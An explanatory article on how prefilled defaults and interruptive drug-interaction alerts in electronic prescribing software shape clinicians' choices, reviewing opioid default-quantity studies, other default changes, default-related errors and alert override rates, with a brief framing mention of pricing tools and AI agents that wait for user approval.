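# Defaults and Required Override Reasons in Clinical Software, and What They Predict for Pricing Tools and AI Agents

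## What does prescribing software put in front of a clinician?

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software clinicians use to keep patient records and order drugs, tests and procedures. Most systems also include clinical decision support, which compares an order with the patient's record and offers guidance. The guidance can be a dashboard, a ready-made set of orders, a value already typed into a field, or a pop-up warning. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a primary-care study, recounts that the US Institute of Medicine wanted such systems to make the right action easy and the wrong one hard. Prefilled values and warnings serve that aim in different ways, which are easiest to see by following a single prescription from start to finish.

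Suppose a doctor wants to prescribe naproxen, a common anti-inflammatory painkiller, for a patient's painful knee. The patient already takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting, and taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding. HL7, which writes many of the data standards for health software, uses warfarin and anti-inflammatory painkillers as a worked example in *Potential Drug-Drug Interaction (PDDI) Clinical Decision Support*, its guide for developers who build drug-interaction checks.

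### One order, step by step

The doctor types the first letters of the drug's name and picks naproxen from a list. HL7's *order-select* specification covers this moment, after the clinician selects an order and before they sign it. The order is still a draft, which the doctor can change or abandon.

A draft prescription needs a dose, a route, a quantity and a duration. The software has often filled in some of these, such as 500 milligrams, by mouth, 60 tablets. Each is a default, meaning the value or outcome that takes effect if the user does nothing. Whoever configured the order form chose the 60, perhaps carefully, perhaps by copying a common pack size. The form can instead require an active choice by leaving the field blank, so that the doctor must enter a number before going on. Neither design produces a message, and a doctor who is happy with 60 tablets may never think about the field.

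The software then checks the order for drug interactions and allergies. In the United States, the federal certification programme for health software has a separate criterion for this check, which applies to products that developers submit for certification to it. Under ONC's *Drug-drug, drug-allergy interaction checks for CPOE* (2024), a page from the federal office that runs the programme, the system must automatically indicate conflicts with the patient's medication and allergy lists before the clinician completes an order in computerized provider order entry (CPOE), the ordering part of the EHR. The criterion requires a warning but lets the developer choose its form, so a pop-up isn't required. It also expects checks only on structured data, so an allergy typed into a free-text note may not be checked.

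When the naproxen order matches a rule, the software shows a message called an alert. Alerts take two broad forms. An interruptive alert covers the work until the user answers or closes it. A passive alert, such as a coloured flag in the chart, lets the user carry on without touching it. Alerts also differ in purpose. The naproxen alert warns the doctor about something they intend to do, while others recommend something the doctor has not ordered, such as a screening test. Usage varies, however. *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (Gani, Litchfield and colleagues, 2025), a review of nine studies of general practitioners' views, uses "alert" only for messages about the consequences of a decision and "prompt" for reminders to perform a task.

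The doctor can cancel the naproxen or override the alert by going ahead against the software's advice. The override rate is the share of displayed alerts that users override. A soft stop is an alert the doctor can dismiss with a click. A hard stop blocks the order unless someone else approves it or the doctor takes some step outside the ordering screen, such as phoning the pharmacy. Designs between the two let the doctor proceed alone but add friction, meaning time, effort or exposure. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) studied alerts at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, where overriding an interaction alert requires a password. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes a children's dosing tool that made prescribers type any out-of-range dose a second time. Its developers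 preferred this to asking for a reason because a doctor may have good grounds to exceed the usual limit and still mistype the number.

More commonly, the software displays a request for a reason. *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2025), a report for a US health research agency, describes the two usual formats, a predefined list and a box for typed text. An entry in either format is an override reason. The report's sample reasons include "Benefits outweigh risks", "Previously tolerated", "Followup scheduled" and "Specialist recommendation". They belong to a scheme of 28 categories, far more than a busy prescriber would read. *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* (Marcilly, Ammenwerth and colleagues, 2018), which merges nine published sets of design advice, recommends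 three or four choices, five at most, each one or two words long, and no typing.

Systems differ in who sees the override reason afterwards. Marcilly and colleagues advise showing it to nurses and pharmacists, but one of the flaws they collected from working systems was that nobody saw it. Boxwala and colleagues point out that patients may see it too, now that more of them can read their own notes. The request is for an accountable justification when the software tells the user beforehand that others will be able to read the reason, for instance because it will go into the patient's record.

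Last, the doctor signs, and the order leaves draft status. Many systems also run the interaction check at this point. HL7 describes this as the conventional arrangement but argues for running the check earlier, when the clinician picks the drug, reasoning that advice takes less effort to use in the middle of a decision than at the end. HL7 presents no trial to support this. A warning at signature reaches the doctor when the dose, quantity and duration are already set and only one click remains.

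### What each design does when the clinician does nothing

In the naproxen order, the doctor usually has less to do if she keeps the default and dismisses the alert. The 60 tablets take effect unless she notices the field, decides on the right number and types it. The alert appears after she has chosen the drug and advises against that choice. To follow the advice, she must give up the order, think of another painkiller and start again, whereas rejecting it takes a click, or a click and a menu item.

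How much shorter overriding an alert is than changing the order depends on the kind of alert. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system*, a study of an emergency department that replaced its rule database, distinguishes alerts that the prescriber can resolve by adjusting the order from those that require a different drug. Dose and route warnings are in the first group, because the doctor can correct one field and continue. Warnings about interactions, duplicate drugs, age or sex are mostly in the second. Software can also make changing the order easier by offering a ready-made alternative. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026), a clinician at a Boston hospital said the alerts that work best bring up the recommended order, so the user need not return to an earlier screen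 to make the change.

Defaults could in principle replace some alerts. Instead of warning that a dose is too high for a patient with failing kidneys, the software could fill in a suitable dose. Khan and Schnipper recommend a similar approach, with guidance on dose and frequency at the time of ordering, but staff at the hospital they studied said such tailored defaults were difficult to build in their EHR, whereas pop-up alerts were easier.

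### Who writes the rules, and why there are so many

Hospitals write few of their interaction rules themselves. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, most alerts came bundled from outside vendors and weren't ranked by how critical they were. Local committees then decide which alerts to add, change or switch off. At the Brigham, these were specialty groups, such as medication safety and nursing, that worked with clinical leads and the information systems team that built the alerts. Individual prescribers have little say. The US certification criterion for interaction checks requires software to let someone adjust alert severity levels, but ONC restricts that ability to named users or system administrators.

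*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), a deregulatory proposal from ASTP/ONC (the newer name for ONC), would remove or revise about forty certification criteria. ASTP/ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists the criterion on safety-enhanced design, which developers must currently meet to certify an interaction check, but not the interaction check itself.

Everyone involved in this chain has a reason to add alerts, and hardly anyone has a reason to remove them. Vendors want a complete inventory so that nobody can fault them for an omission. Patient safety staff want to prevent a repeat of last month's accident, and the committee members whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed described a strong preference for too many warnings over too few. Inspectors and regulators add to the pressure. An alert is also cheaper than changing how people work. The hospital, for example, used pop-ups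 to make staff check patients' medication lists instead of hiring and training pharmacy technicians to do it. Clinicians also request pop-ups, often without knowing that the software can do anything else.

The Brigham retired between zero and two alerts a month from a pool of thousands. Its information systems team met monthly to review alerts with very low acceptance, usually 1% or less, and took some back to the committees that had approved them, which were often reluctant to drop them. This account comes from 22 people at one hospital, only seven of whom worked in governance, and most of the several hundred people the researchers approached never replied. Still, the incentives the 22 describe are not unique to Boston.

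Inaccurate records add still more alerts. Opioids commonly cause itching, and if someone records the itching as an allergy, an allergy alert fires at each new opioid order until someone corrects the entry. A study that Khan and Schnipper cite found that interruptive alerts for inpatients at one large academic health system fired 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or just under five seconds per alert.

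Alert fatigue is the usual name for the decline in clinicians' attention to alerts as the number of alerts, or the share that do not matter, grows. Not every override is a result of alert fatigue, because a doctor may read a warning carefully and find it irrelevant to the patient. Gani and colleagues similarly distinguish reminders that general practitioners justifiably ignore from pertinent or urgent ones that they also disregard.

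### How researchers measure the effects

The EHR logs the order, the alert, the click that closed it and any reason the user gave, all linked to a named clinician and patient. Few workplaces record small decisions so completely. Standards bodies have begun to set a common format. HL7's *CDS Hooks*, a specification that lets an EHR call outside rule services, includes a channel for reporting what the user did with each piece of advice. The format of these reports still limits what anyone can count. The interaction guide distinguishes four outcomes (accepted, ignored, dismissed with a reason, dismissed without one), but the record in HL7's *StructureDefinition CDSHooksFeedback* has codes for only two, accepted and overridden, with an optional reason.

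Logs omit other information too. If the doctor dropped the naproxen and prescribed paracetamol, the emergency department study's data would show an alert with no order and a separate order with no alert. Nothing in the data linked the two, so the researchers would count the paracetamol as an independent order. Defaults raise a similar problem, because a log that shows 60 tablets doesn't record whether the doctor judged 60 to be right or never looked at the number.

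Researchers have several designs for getting round these limits:

- A log count tallies alerts and responses over a period, as when *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found 7,098 interaction alerts among 92,272 drug orders at one hospital, and it shows how often something happens but not whether the clinicians were right.
- A before-and-after study compares orders on either side of a change to the software, and it can show that prescribing shifted but not that the software caused the shift, since other things may have changed in the same months.
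- In a randomised trial the software assigns some clinicians or clinics to the new design and the rest to the old one, so that a difference larger than chance would produce is evidence of the design's effect.
- In a chart review, clinicians read the records of patients whose alerts were overridden and judge each case, which is the only one of these methods that can identify an appropriate override, one that the reviewers find clinically right.
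- Interviews bring out the reasons and irritations that a log cannot hold, though from those who agree to talk.

Randomising by clinician or site rather than by patient matters in these designs because a doctor who sees a new default with one patient and the old one with the next may carry a habit from the first to the second, which would blur the comparison. Hospitals can also test a new alert in silent mode, where it runs in the background, unseen by clinicians, while staff record how often it would have fired and how accurately. At the Brigham this usually lasts a few weeks. Staff can learn how the rule performs before any clinician has to dismiss it, but not how clinicians will respond. Chart reviews are also limited by what the charts contain and by how well reviewers agree with one another. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review,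 brings together judgements from such reviews.

These two designs, a value that stands if people do nothing and a message they must clear before they can go on, also matter outside medicine. Some pricing software applies a recommended price unless a manager steps in, and some AI agents halt until a user approves an action.

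## How far does a default quantity change what is prescribed?

Most of the research on default quantities concerns opioids, the strong painkillers that include oxycodone and codeine. American hospitals had good reason to start there, since opioids were behind a national epidemic of addiction and overdose, and many patients have leftover tablets that other people can misuse. Two doctors in the same hospital may also prescribe quite different amounts for the same injury, so a default quantity could change how much they prescribe.

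### Ten tablets in the Bronx

Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, ran a randomised trial at Montefiore Medical Center, the largest health system in the Bronx, New York. They matched similar sites among 32 primary care sites and four emergency departments, then randomised within the matches. At the intervention sites, the default for every new order of a short-acting opioid was 10 tablets, which is three to five days' supply for most people. At the control sites the form stayed as it was, usually with 30 tablets or a blank. Prescribers at all sites could enter any quantity. The analysis covered 21,331 adults who had no recent cancer diagnosis and had received no opioid in the previous six months, and it ran from six months before the change to 18 months after it.

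The share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38.3% to 54.1% at the intervention sites, and from 28.4% to 36.0% at the control sites, where the software had not changed. The researchers therefore attributed only the extra change at the intervention sites to the default, a method called difference-in-differences. After adjusting for differences between sites, prescribers and patients, they estimated the effect at 7.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 9.2). A simple before-and-after study of the intervention sites would have attributed almost 16 points to the default, about twice as much. Most of the other opioid studies use that design, so their estimates are probably too high. The effect was 2 points larger after the first six months than during them.

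The average prescription shrank by an estimated 2.1 tablets (0.9 to 3.3), which seems small beside a shift of 7.6 points. The average changed little because larger prescriptions held most of the tablets. Prescriptions at the intervention sites averaged 25.3 tablets after the change, so 100 of them came to 2,530 tablets. Of those 100, 54 were for 10 tablets or fewer and together held at most 540 tablets, about a fifth of the total. The other 46 held at least 1,990, or about 43 each.

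Suppose the default brings eight more of the 100 prescriptions down to 10 tablets. If each would otherwise have been for 20, the total falls by 80 tablets, or 0.8 per prescription. If each would have been for 30, the usual old default, the average falls by 1.6. Either way the average changes little, because large prescriptions account for most of the tablets and a prescriber who wants to give a patient 60 can still enter 60. The estimated reduction of 2.1 is a little larger than either figure, so some prescribers presumably also reduced larger orders, but not to as few as 10.

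The 2.1-tablet result is less reliable than the result for the share of prescriptions at 10 or fewer tablets. Before adjustment, the average fell by 6.9 tablets at the intervention sites and by 10.4 at the control sites, where prescriptions had started out larger, so the proportional falls were about equal. The default's advantage appears only after statistical adjustment, and prescription sizes varied so much that a few very large orders could swing the average. Such orders can't swing the share at 10 or fewer, and the raw difference in that share, 8.2 percentage points, is close to the adjusted one.

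Bachhuber and colleagues also checked whether smaller prescriptions had left patients with too little medication. They found no significant difference in repeat opioid prescriptions, primary care visits, emergency visits or hospital admissions over the next 30 days. Patients at the intervention sites received 2.7 fewer tablets in total, including repeat prescriptions, though the difference in total opioid dose was not significant. The researchers had data only on care within Montefiore and none on patients' pain.

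An exploratory analysis was less reassuring about patients prescribed schedule II opioids, the US legal category for the stronger drugs in this trial. Compared with its effect on patients given weaker drugs, the default raised these patients' repeat prescriptions by 4.8 points and emergency visits by 1.7 points. They also ended the month with more opioid, equivalent to about five small oxycodone tablets. Bachhuber and colleagues suggest that some of these patients may have come back because 10 tablets had not controlled their pain, and they recommend studying separate defaults for stronger and weaker drugs. Subgroup findings like this often fail to hold up, but a single default is likely to be wrong for some patients when their injuries range from a sprained ankle to a broken hip.

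### What one tablet of default is worth

The Bronx trial tested one default quantity. Montoy, Coralic and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Default Electronic Medical Record Settings With Health Care Professional Patterns*, tested several at two emergency departments in the San Francisco Bay Area. Every four weeks for 20 weeks, they changed the default for three common opioids without telling the prescribers, choosing at random between 5, 10, 15 and a blank field. The study covered 104 prescribers and 4,320 prescriptions, including those from the eight weeks before and the eight weeks after, when the hospitals used their ordinary defaults.

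Prescribers ordered 0.19 more tablets (0.15 to 0.22) for each extra tablet in the default, according to Healio's *Default EMR settings improve opioid prescribing practices* (2020). HCPLive's *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount of Prescribed Opioids* (2020) reports that the figure fell to 0.08 (0.04 to 0.12) after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Cutting a default from 20 tablets to 10 would therefore reduce the average prescription, which was 14.8 tablets before the study, by between 0.8 and 1.9 tablets.

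The quantity prescribed does not rise steadily with the default. Prescribers wrote 1.8 fewer tablets with a default of 5 than with a default of 10, but also 1.8 fewer than with a default of 15, so lowering the default from 15 to 10 seems to have had almost no effect. Of 15 comparisons between pairs of settings, eight went in the expected direction, six showed no difference, and one went in the opposite direction, with prescribers ordering 1.4 more tablets with a default of 10 than with a default of 12.

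The study's design probably explains that odd result. *Opioid Prescriptions Affected by Computer Settings* (Fernandez, 2020), an account published by the university, gives the ordinary defaults as 12 at Highland Hospital in Oakland and 20 at the UCSF Medical Center. The researchers did not randomise either number, so a comparison between 10 and 12 partly reflects differences between the two hospitals together and Highland alone, and between different months. Nine of the 15 comparisons involve a 12 or a 20. Bachhuber and colleagues cite the result as a sign that a default can be too low, but it does not support that conclusion.

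Before-and-after studies of lowered defaults give somewhat larger ratios. *Reduction in Hospital System Opioid Prescribing for Acute Pain* (Slovis, Riggio and colleagues, 2021) summarises a study by Chiu and colleagues of surgical patients at three hospitals that cut the default from 30 tablets to 12. The median prescription fell from 30 tablets to 20, and the average fell by 5.2 tablets, or 0.29 for each tablet taken off the default. Refill rates did not change. *Influences of Software Changes on Oxycodone Prescribing*, a review of records at an Australian emergency department, found that oxycodone prescriptions were 4.55 tablets smaller after the hospital changed its default quantities.

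Hospitals have usually changed default quantities without telling anyone, partly for fear that clinicians would deliberately type the old number back in. *Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed* (Johnson, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports a change that was announced beforehand, in two emails and at two staff meetings. In March 2021, the default for six opioids was cut from 20 tablets to 12. The average prescription fell from 14.0 to 12.0 tablets (the estimated drop ranges from 1.4 to 2.6), or 0.25 tablets for each tablet cut from the default. Announcing the change evidently did not cancel its effect, but we can't tell whether it added to it, since no group got the new default without the announcement.

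Johnson and colleagues argue that, with a starting average of 14, a default of 12 could not be expected to save more than two tablets. That assumes the average won't fall below the default, but their own physicians averaged 12.2 tablets when the form proposed 20, and 11.0 once it proposed 12. Many of these physicians must have been typing over the 20 for years. But Johnson and colleagues are right that the further people already are from the old default, the less a hospital gains by lowering it.

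### Leaving the field blank

A hospital can also remove the default quantity rather than change it, so that prescribers must enter a number themselves. *By Default* (Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues, 2018) examines an academic emergency department that replaced a default of 20 tablets with an empty field in January 2014, without announcing the change. The share of opioid prescriptions for exactly 20 tablets fell from 50% to 23%, though 20 was still the most common quantity. The median fell from 20 to 15. The share below 20 rose from 43% to 68%, and the share above 20 rose slightly, from 7.1% to 8.8%.

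Santistevan and colleagues think the wider spread may reflect better prescribing, with fewer tablets for minor pain and more for serious pain. They did not check this against diagnoses or pain scores, and they acknowledge that each doctor may instead have used one preferred number for everyone. Over the same period, the number of patients who got any opioid fell by about 30%, from 152 to 107 per 1,000 adults sent home. The empty field is unlikely to account for that drop, so a general shift in attitudes may also explain at least part of the change in tablets.

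*Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports on an emergency department in Memphis that removed its default of 20 tablets for the combination of oxycodone and acetaminophen (paracetamol) in March 2018. Between the four months before the change and the four months after, the average quantity prescribed fell by 15%, from 18.2 tablets to 15.4, and the median fell from 20 to 12. Prescribers in the Bay Area study also ordered less when the quantity was left blank, two tablets fewer than with a default of 20.

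In another study that Slovis and colleagues summarise, Zwank and colleagues expected the quantity prescribed to fall when an emergency department removed a lower default of 15. The average instead rose from 15.3 to 15.8.

*Association between electronic medical record implementation of default opioid prescription quantities*, by Delgado and colleagues, studied the reverse change in two emergency departments whose old software left the quantity blank and whose new software filled in 10. The share of prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets more than doubled, from 20.6% to 43.3%. Most of the increase came from prescriptions for 11 to 19 tablets, which fell from 33.5% to 20.1%, and the share for 20 fell from 22.8% to 16.1%. Many of those prescribers had already been prescribing close to 10 tablets, so the typical prescription shrank by less than two.

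| Study | Old default | New default | Tablets per prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiu and colleagues | 30 | 12 | median 30 to 20 |
| Johnson and colleagues | 20 | 12 | mean 14.0 to 12.0 |
| Santistevan and colleagues | 20 | blank | median 20 to 15 |
| Lord and colleagues | 20 | blank | mean 18.2 to 15.4 |
| Zwank and colleagues | 15 | blank | mean 15.3 to 15.8 |
| Delgado and colleagues | blank | 10 | medians 11.3 to 10.0 and 12.6 to 10.9 |

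Without a default, emergency clinicians in these studies seem to prescribe an average of between 11 and 16 tablets. A default of 20 raises that average, so removing it brings the average down. A default of 15 is about what they would have written anyway, which would explain why Zwank and colleagues saw no fall. A default of 10 lowers the average a little. On this reading, the effect of an active choice depends almost entirely on how bad the default it replaces was. The studies come from different hospitals and years, though, and all six in the table are before-and-after comparisons.

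### Prescribers and prescriptions that did not move

The averages hide groups on whom the change had no visible effect. In Memphis, emergency doctors and the surgeons in charge cut their prescriptions by about five tablets, and the emergency department's nurse practitioners and physician assistants cut theirs by more than six. Surgical residents, doctors still in specialist training, wrote more of these prescriptions than any other group, but cut theirs by only 0.3 of a tablet. The surgical nurse practitioners and physician assistants cut theirs by 0.2. Neither of these last two changes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

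Lord and colleagues consider two explanations for why junior surgical staff kept prescribing twenty tablets after that default was removed from the form. Twenty may have been the right number for trauma patients, or the staff may have learned the number from the old default and kept typing it. The researchers lean towards the second explanation because senior surgeons treated similar patients and did cut their prescriptions. That is plausible, but they also mention that feedback and communication differed between roles during the study, and they had no data on injuries or pain.

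Local habits probably affect how far prescribers follow a default more than their job does. Johnson and colleagues found that nurse practitioners and physician assistants cut their prescriptions by 2.3 and 2.8 tablets, against 1.2 for physicians. In Memphis, however, staff with the same job titles made the largest cut in emergency medicine and virtually none in surgery. Individuals matter as well. In the San Francisco study, a few nurse practitioners kept their group's average high by continuing to order far more than 12 tablets.

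Defaults have a similarly limited effect on large prescriptions. Slovis and colleagues examined 78,246 prescriptions from the hospitals and clinics of Thomas Jefferson University in Philadelphia, excluding emergency departments and patients with chronic pain. In August 2018 the organisation set the default for all oral opioids to 10 tablets, made the duration field compulsory and left only one shortcut button, for three days. The median prescription fell from 54 tablets to 42, still more than four times the new default.

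The lower end of the distribution fell much further than the middle, with the lower quartile dropping from 40 tablets to 18. The median codeine prescription fell from 42 tablets to 20, and the median oxycodone prescription from 56 to 42. The medians for morphine and hydromorphone, another strong opioid, stayed at 60. Some patients on these two drugs probably had long-term pain that the researchers' filter missed, which would have made a 10-tablet default irrelevant to them.

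Three changes took effect on the same day, so nobody can tell how much of this the default quantity caused. Slovis and colleagues still multiply the 12-tablet fall in the median by nearly 3,300 prescriptions a month to estimate almost 40,000 fewer tablets a month, then scale that up to two billion a year for the whole country. They call the national figure likely extreme. The local figure is unreliable too, because the fall in the total can't be calculated from the fall in the median, and large prescriptions account for most of the total.

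Prescribing fewer tablets does not necessarily bring the quantity closer to what patients use. In the scoping review *Experiences and Outcomes of Using e-Prescribing for Opioids*, six of eight articles on default quantities reported lower opioid doses. One study in the review asked patients how much they had used. After the default was introduced, 58% said they had used half or less of what they received, and that proportion had not improved.

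### Defaults for brand, duration and referral

A default can have a larger effect when the clinician has less at stake in the choice. *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior* studied a health system that changed its default to a 90-day supply. The share of prescriptions for statins, which lower cholesterol, written for 90 days rose from 70.7% to 91.7%. That increase was 20.3 percentage points larger than the change for a thyroid drug over the same months. Patients typically take statins for years, so few doctors are likely to have a clinical reason to prefer a 30-day supply to a 90-day one.

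The change also narrowed gaps between groups of patients. Before it, Black and Hispanic patients, people on Medicaid (public insurance for those on low incomes) and people in poorer areas were less likely to get the longer supply. Afterwards those gaps closed, except the one between Hispanic and non-Hispanic White patients, which shrank from 19.9 percentage points to 6.9. A default applies equally to every patient unless somebody changes it, so there are fewer chances to treat patients unequally.

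The effect on generic prescribing was more modest. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a systematic review, summarises a 2015 study by Patel and colleagues at four clinics with 255 physicians. When a physician at one of the intervention clinics searched for a brand-name drug, the first list of results showed only the generic equivalents, which goes further than a default. Relative to the other clinics, generic prescribing rose by 10.5% for beta blockers (a heart and blood pressure drug) and by 4% for statins. For proton-pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid, the 2.1% rise was within the range of chance. Some record systems now order the generic unless the prescriber specifies otherwise, including the one used in *Real-Time Prescription Benefit Tool Availability and Prescription Medication Fill Rates*, a trial of software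 that suggests cheaper drugs.

Defaults can also set when treatment ends. Galimam, Panozzo and colleagues (2022), in *"Antibiotic hardstop" on electronic prescribing*, studied two Australian hospitals whose new prescribing system ended antibiotic orders after five days unless a prescriber stepped in. They call this a hardstop, but it was a default because prescribers could switch it off. Treatment for pneumonia or an infected flare-up of chronic lung disease was about two days shorter after the change. The hospitals had moved from paper to electronic prescribing at the same time, so the researchers could not say how much of the reduction was due to the five-day setting.

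The automatic stop applied to 34 of the 100 patients sampled afterwards. Doctors deliberately ended treatment for 12, switched 10 from a drip to tablets and continued treatment unchanged for another 10. The last two patients missed doses their doctors had intended, one for 24 hours and the other for 48. One factor was a stop that fell on a weekend, when fewer staff were working. Neither patient had any recorded harm. An oversight is more serious here than with a default tablet quantity, because a doctor who does nothing takes the patient off an antibiotic instead of giving them a standard amount.

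Referral defaults have produced the largest changes in behaviour. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, randomised 15 community cancer clinics in Tennessee. Palliative care is specialist care for the symptoms and distress of serious illness. Guidelines recommend it early in advanced cancer, but oncologists often refer late. At the intervention clinics, an algorithm identified patients with advanced lung or digestive-tract cancer, and the software messaged their clinician. Unless the clinician opted out within 48 hours, the referral went ahead and a nurse rang the patient to offer an appointment. Clinicians who opted out were to reply with a reason.

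Clinicians kept the default referral for 265 of 296 patients (89.5%), and 166 of those patients agreed to go. Within 12 weeks, 43.9% of patients at the intervention clinics had completed a visit, compared with 8.3% at the control clinics, where clinicians had to start the referral themselves. The default applied only to the clinician's decision, and most of the remaining losses came from patients who declined. The figures also include any effects of the nurse's phone call and the request for a reason, which the trial could not separate from the effect of the default.

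There was much less evidence that patients benefited. After 24 weeks, quality of life and patients' sense of being heard and understood did not differ significantly between the groups. Survival was the same in both groups, and the share of dying patients who entered a hospice only in their last three days did not differ significantly. Among patients who died, fewer at the intervention clinics had received cancer drugs in their final two weeks (six of 92 against 14 of 87), a borderline result on small numbers. The quality-of-life comparison was weak because only about half of those who answered the first survey answered any later one. Still, a fivefold rise in visits with no measurable gain in how patients felt is a reason not to treat orders as a measure of health. Most of the opioid studies counted only tablets.

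### When the default is wrong

Clinicians who accept good defaults without thinking will also accept bad ones. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2013), a state agency that collects reports of medical errors, analysed 324 reports in which a default value in an EHR had played a part. The most common errors were wrong times (200 reports), followed by wrong doses (71) and problems with automatic stops (28). Analysts could find the source of the bad value in 168 reports, and in 128 of those someone had failed to change a default.

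The agency classed 314 of the reports (97%) as errors without harm. Four patients suffered temporary harm. One received more muscle relaxant than the clinician intended because someone accepted the default dose. Another got an extra dose of morphine when staff accepted a default time too soon after the previous dose. A third ran a high temperature after a default stop time cancelled an antibiotic; Galimam and colleagues narrowly avoided the same accident in Australia. In the fourth case, a default note assigned a drug to the respiratory therapists, so the nurses didn't give it, and the patient's sodium level kept rising.

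These counts are not error rates, because nobody knows how many defaults staff accepted in those years and hospitals do not report every mistake. I Advance Senior Care's *EHR default values could lead to medication errors* describes how the analysts started from 1,249 reports, kept the 487 that contained the word "default", and confirmed 324 as relevant. If a nurse wrote only that a dose had been too high, the report would have been left out.

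Some of the errors happened without a clinician accepting a default. In 19 reports the system had overwritten a value the user had typed, and in 16 it had filled in fields the user had left empty. A blank field therefore forces an active choice only if the software does not fill it in. In nine others the default no longer matched clinical practice. The agency advised hospitals to check whether their software lets users easily tell the data they entered from the data the system supplied.

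## How often are alerts overridden, and how often rightly?

Clinicians often keep defaults, but they override most of the alerts they see. Writers commonly put the share above 90%. A recent narrative review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, lists rates above 90% for drug-interaction alerts as an established finding across health systems. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* states only that override rates can exceed 90%. Many hospitals record rates that high, but others record 60% or lower. Researchers also differ in which alerts they count and what they treat as an override.

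### Where the 90% figure comes from

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that physicians in a primary care study by Weingart and colleagues overrode 91.2% of drug-allergy alerts and 89.4% of high-severity interaction alerts in the last three months of 2000. It attributes the overrides to an alerting threshold that was too low. Later log counts are similar. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of the 7,098 interaction alerts they saw in 2020. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) puts the override rate in Riyadh at 95.2%. Another much-cited figure, 95.1%, comes from four days of records at a teaching hospital in June 2013.

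Two recent reviews have averaged the override rates from studies of this kind. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) covers 16 studies and gives an average of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 85% to 95%. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) found an average of 79.8% (73.0% to 86.7%) in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed.

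Those intervals describe how uncertain the average is. Override rates vary far more between hospitals, from 55.4% to 95.7% in the individual studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues collected. The 2024 meta-analysis also reports an I² of 100%, an estimate that virtually all of the variation between studies comes from real differences rather than chance. An average of such studies depends heavily on which ones it includes, which is probably why the two pooled figures are ten points apart.

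Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, found that prescribers at the main teaching hospital in Leuven, Belgium, overrode even "very severe" alerts 88.2% of the time, out of 38,409 they saw in two years. Physicians and pharmacists there sort interactions into "very severe", "severe" and "other". A very severe alert stops the order until the prescriber types a justification and confirms it with a password.

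Prescribers at the Harvard-affiliated primary care practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had a much lower override rate, overriding 60.2% of 24,849 interaction alerts between 2009 and 2011. The practices used their own software, with about 5,000 interaction rules drawn largely from commercial databases, and a committee had spent years removing rules that produced false alarms. The software sorted alerts into three levels. Level 1 alerts, for life-threatening combinations, required the doctor to stop one of the drugs before going on. Level 2 alerts let the doctor cancel the order or pick a reason and proceed, and all the overrides in the study come from this level. Level 3 alerts didn't interrupt. The gap between 60% in Boston and 92% in Medina is therefore at least partly due to different lists of alerts, and it is weak evidence that the doctors differ.

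Other recent figures are also below 90%. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (2018), Bell, Garfield and colleagues watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital instead of relying on logs. The prescribers overrode 69% of 199 alerts.

### What goes into the rate

Override rates vary widely by type of alert. The systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, which covers 23 studies, reports override rates of 82% to 96.8% for dose alerts, 56.3% to 95.6% for interaction alerts, and 2.1% to 87.1% for geriatric alerts, which warn about drugs that are risky for older patients. Rates also vary by department. In one hospital in the review, emergency doctors overrode 94% of warnings about drugs that should not be combined, while doctors on the general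 wards overrode 57%.

A study can yield two quite different override rates, depending on which alerts the researchers count. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, examined three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. The rate in Becker's Hospital Review's *73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden* covers allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. The systematic review lists the same study at 46.2%, the lowest rate in its table, probably because it also counts suggestions about age, kidney function and cheaper or preferred substitutes.

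A doctor's knowledge of the patient can affect overrides more than the content of the alert does. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines alerts that fire when a doctor prescribes a painkiller of the naproxen family to someone whose genes slow its breakdown. Between 2020 and 2024, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 such alerts (37%), with no clear trend over the years. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken one of these painkillers before and 37 of 949 (about 4%) when the patient had not. Emergency clinicians overrode 4% and rheumatologists 57%. Rheumatologists treat many people who have relied on these drugs for years, so the difference between specialties may well reflect prior use.

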